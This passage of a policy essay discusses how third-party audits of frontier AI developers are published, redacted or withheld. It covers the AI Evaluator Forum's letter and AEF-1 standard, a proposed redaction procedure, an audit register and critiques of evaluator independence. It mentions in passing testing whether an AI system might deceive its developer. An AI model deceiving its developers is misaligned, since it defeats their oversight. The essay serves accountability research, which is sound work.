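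The small number of companies also makes anonymity less useful. The PCAOB can describe a faulty audit without identifying the client because there are thousands of listed companies. If a report describes an unnamed AI developer's coding agents in any detail, readers may guess which of four or five companies built them. Auditors therefore cannot rely on removing a company's name to make it comfortable with publication.

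Methods for auditing frontier AI are still unsettled, so a company can reasonably object to the public treating an experimental test as a pass or a fail, especially if the next auditor might get a different answer. But outsiders also have more reason to examine a new method than an established one. Readers of New York's audits at least knew what an impact ratio was. Nobody has an equally simple measure of whether an AI system might deceive its developer, so a conclusion published without the auditor's reasoning is less useful.

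None of these cases tested the candour argument directly. A direct test would compare what employees told auditors when they expected publication with what similar employees said when they did not. AI auditors could try a limited version of this by recording how many serious problems they learned about from interviews under different publication terms, though companies that accept publication may also differ from the rest in other ways.

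The cases suggest that people's candour depends on which readers they fear. An OpenAI engineer who remembers the three dismissed researchers may worry mainly about managers, who receive the full report, so keeping it from the public would do little to reassure that engineer. Private interviews, a ban on retaliation, and a promise not to tell the company who said what would help more. That promise would be hard to keep under Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

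A company might still be less willing to give a damaging document to a voluntary auditor if it knows the public will read the conclusion. That is a better reason to delay publication briefly or keep the working papers private than to never publish the findings.

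## How to publish a redacted report that readers can rely on

Even when a redaction is justified, readers cannot see the missing passage, so they need another way to learn who removed it, on what ground, and whether the conclusion still holds. They also need to know about audits that never led to a public report. Evaluators and governments have started to write rules for redactions but have paid much less attention to audits that go unpublished.

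### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter

Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in September. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. The signatories want auditors to be independent of the companies and to publish their evidence as well as their findings. Under their proposal, a company could remove material only through a "time-limited redaction process", and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety.

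The word "critical" should keep a company from redacting every fact that a rival might find mildly useful. But the letter does not specify how long the process may last or who decides whether an interest is critical.

The signatories also propose that each company admit several audit organisations, which could tell readers where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff. Auditors could contact the board directly and speak to employees one-on-one. They would have some protection against retaliatory lawsuits and losing their funding over an unwelcome finding. OpenAI's November agreements fall short of this because OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, so they were partly proposing terms for their own work.

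### What AEF-1 adds

The letter cites an earlier Forum standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as an example of terms that the industry could adopt more widely. The Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio and the think tank RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

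AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise them:

- The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- It has enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests.
- It has enough time for a thorough assessment.
- It controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

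The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. Readers can then see which conditions the test met, instead of knowing only that "independent experts tested this model." METR, for example, used the checklist in its report on four companies.

A good checklist does not guarantee that the evaluator could repeat the work. Adan and colleagues give the example of a 2025 test of AI agents run jointly by several governments' institutes. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models. Readers who doubt a redacted report need another organisation that can repeat the test, and an organisation that only wrote some of the questions may be unable to.

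### Canada's advice to evaluators

The Forum's letter limits what a company may remove. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute discusses what evaluators themselves should publish or withhold. ISED, Canada's industry department, houses the institute. The post is part of a series by an international network of government institutes. According to UK AISI, participants in one of the network's discussions had said that what to share was an open question.

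ISED's starting point is to publish as much as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should explain the test's purpose, the kind of use it is meant to represent, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Describing the kind of use matters because results often do not carry over to other uses. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

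Evaluators should almost always report statistical uncertainty too. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. Similarly, if a company used 85% as its danger threshold when deciding whether to release a model, a score of 83% would not be good evidence that the model was below it.

ISED also wants evaluators to disclose how far they relied on automated analysis and how much of it people checked. METR and Redwood disclosed that they had so much material in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Readers are better off knowing this, even though it exposed the investigation to criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't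 look independent at all* (2026) called it "not exactly a complete study".

ISED distinguishes three audiences for sensitive details. The developer may need everything, including the vulnerabilities. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under controls. The public gets enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Where evaluators cannot publish a dangerous set of questions, they can describe how they wrote and checked it, and perhaps publish some harmless examples made up for the purpose. They should also hold back a large proportion of ordinary test questions, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

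The Canadian post covers technical tests, not contracts. It has no procedure for cases where a company and an evaluator disagree about a redaction, or where a company abandons an audit.

### A procedure from contract to final review

The proposals so far, together with rules from other industries, suggest a fuller procedure:

1. Before the work starts, the company and the auditor publish the terms, including the scope, the access, who pays, the permitted grounds for redaction and the date the report is due. OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. If they also publish what they agreed, readers can tell a narrow audit from a heavily redacted one.
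2. The auditor sends the company a draft. The company has a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to correct errors and request redactions. The auditor does not have to accept comments on its conclusions, but the company can publish a reply.
3. For each redaction, the company cites one of the agreed grounds and explains the harm. The public report shows where the gap is and gives the ground.
4. The auditor adds a redaction statement, explaining whether the missing material affects its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.
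5. If the two sides cannot agree on a redaction, either can take it to an outside referee.
6. The auditor lodges the full report with a regulator or, failing that, with an independent committee of the company's board, so that somebody outside management can compare the two versions.
7. The auditor publishes the public report on the due date, even if the referee has not yet ruled. Any disputed passage stays blank, and the report marks it as disputed.
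8. Each redaction has a review date. The company has to show that the reason still applies, or the auditor publishes the passage. An employee's name might stay out permanently.

AI auditors have already used several of these steps, though rarely together.

| Step | Use in AI audits by late 2026 | Proposals and future rules |
|---|---|---|
| Terms published in advance | Apollo and Transluce described their terms with OpenAI in November | The Forum's letter calls for transparency about terms |
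| Comment period | METR gave companies a week with its draft on four developers | None needed |
| Reason for each redaction | METR can explain the nature of Anthropic's redactions | Illinois will require reasons from 2028 |
| Redaction statement | METR has published several; OpenAI's summer pilot did not let the auditors disclose redactions independently | None needed |
| Outside referee | No known use | The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official review some redactions |
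| Full report to the board | OpenAI has agreed to this for Transluce's findings | The White House Accord has a board committee receive auditors' reports |
| Full report to a regulator | The EU's code provides for it where confidentiality allows | The FRONTIER Act would require it |
| Review date for redactions | No known use | An extension of the letter's time-limited process |

Anthropic's terms with METR come closest to combining reasons with a redaction statement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR considers the removal justified, without revealing the content. That puts some pressure on Anthropic to redact sparingly, but a redacted passage stays out of the report even if METR disagrees.

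A referee could settle such disputes. For example, the invented company that switched off part of its monitoring to free computing power for training might object that publishing this reason would reveal to rivals that it is short of computing power. The referee would read the passage and both sides' arguments in confidence, then order publication, allow the redaction or propose another wording. "To free resources for other work" would keep most of the explanation without revealing the shortage.

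The company and the auditor should choose the referee before the work starts, when neither knows what they will disagree about. The referee's fee should not depend on the ruling. It may be hard to find someone who understands frontier AI well enough and has no ties to a developer, so a retired judge with a technical adviser might be the practical choice. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and a board committee, but both are part of OpenAI's governance.

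Once a federal agency has the full report, people can request it under FOIA. Legislators should decide in advance how much of it to protect from disclosure, since a developer that expects the full text to be released may share less with the auditor. Having a committee of the developer's board hold the report instead avoids this problem, but the committee has a commercial interest in withholding bad news.

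### How a silent exit misleads

None of these steps helps if the company can leave the audit before publication without telling anyone. Suppose auditors examine ten companies and reach adverse conclusions about three. If two of those three leave silently, the public sees eight reports, one of them adverse. The apparent rate of adverse findings is then 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%.

If a developer publishes eight of ten audit reports, all eight may be completely honest and still give a misleading impression of the full set. A redaction statement cannot correct that impression, because the two missing reports have no public version to attach one to.

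The third company also suffers for its openness. It looks like the only poor performer among eight, although the two that left did equally badly. Its managers may decide to leave too next time, and readers would then see seven reports with no adverse findings.

### Why silence does not always give companies away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, companies will reveal even fairly bad news because buyers assume that silence means something worse.

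In a simple example, audits grade five companies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with one company at each grade. If none of them publishes its grade, a buyer has to assume that each is average, a 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing, so they do. The buyer now knows that the silent companies have grades of 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the company with a 2 also publishes. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and the buyer can infer its grade.

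The argument requires the buyer to know that every company has a grade. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad news when outsiders are unsure whether they have any news to disclose. In the example of the ten audits, suppose 20 other companies never commissioned an audit. The public then sees 22 silent companies, and only two of them, about 9%, are hiding an adverse report. A customer who avoided every silent company would be wrong about the other 20, so the two can stay silent without revealing their adverse reports. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, an employer's silence was similarly ambiguous.

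There are far fewer than 30 frontier developers, and most people following the field know that the leading ones use outside auditors. But each developer can commission many audits, so if a system card describes three, readers cannot tell whether there were three or ten.

A company's silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result when publishing could harm the company. It may withhold even a good result to protect a trade secret or to avoid giving its opponents material for a lawsuit.

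### A public register of commissioned audits

A public register would make missing reports visible. The company and the auditor would enter each audit when they signed the contract, before either knew the result. The entry would name both of them and give the audit's scope, start date and report deadline. They would update it when the report came out or the deadline changed. If one of them ended the audit early, they would record which one did so and whether the auditor had already sent the company any findings.

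With such a register, readers of the eight reports would know that two were missing and which companies to question. They could not tell whether the missing audits were adverse, but they could work out that between one and three of the ten audits were (10% to 30%).

Medical researchers already do something similar. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, partly because companies had left unfavourable trials unpublished.

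An AI register would need some exceptions. A developer could reasonably object to announcing an unreleased model, so an entry might identify the model by a code and give its name later. Audits can also end early for innocent reasons, such as a developer cancelling the model, so the register should have room for an explanation. It would need to cover only assessments that the company might later cite to reassure the public, not private advice.

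Evaluators could start a register without waiting for a law. The field is small enough that a register used only by the Forum's members could cover much of the important work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and that body could host the register instead.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

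Readers who cannot see the full report have to trust the auditor's redaction statement. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members have not earned this trust. In his first article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he objects that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He cites the head of one member organisation, who previously worked for OpenAI and a grant-making charity. He thinks people would not accept such arrangements if the companies were BP and Shell.

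Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have given their shares to charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. He considers this irrelevant because he is criticising the structure and how it looks to the public. His article does not identify any finding that an evaluator changed to please a donor. But METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which he quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". A conflict can meet that test without changing a finding.

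People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. This is the only response he reports, and it led to a more detailed attack in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is a question on the AEF-1 checklist about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research speed was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks in the disclosures section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer would have missed them. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, has researchers disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

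AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that this does not show Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. He also objects that the standard lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

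The Forum could fix much of this by adding questions about recent employment, job talks, donors and competitors. But a disclosure form cannot remove an evaluator's incentive to stay on good terms with the company to secure future access. Adan and colleagues found related problems in 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent. Most of those projects tested how well models worked in African languages and settings, so they are only a rough guide to audits of frontier developers.

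The Forum recognises the danger in its letter and calls for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that all frontier developers would pay into. This would stop one company from cutting off an auditor's income, but the money would still come from the industry, and the company could still refuse the auditor access next time. Illinois's law does not solve that problem either, because a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different auditor the following year.
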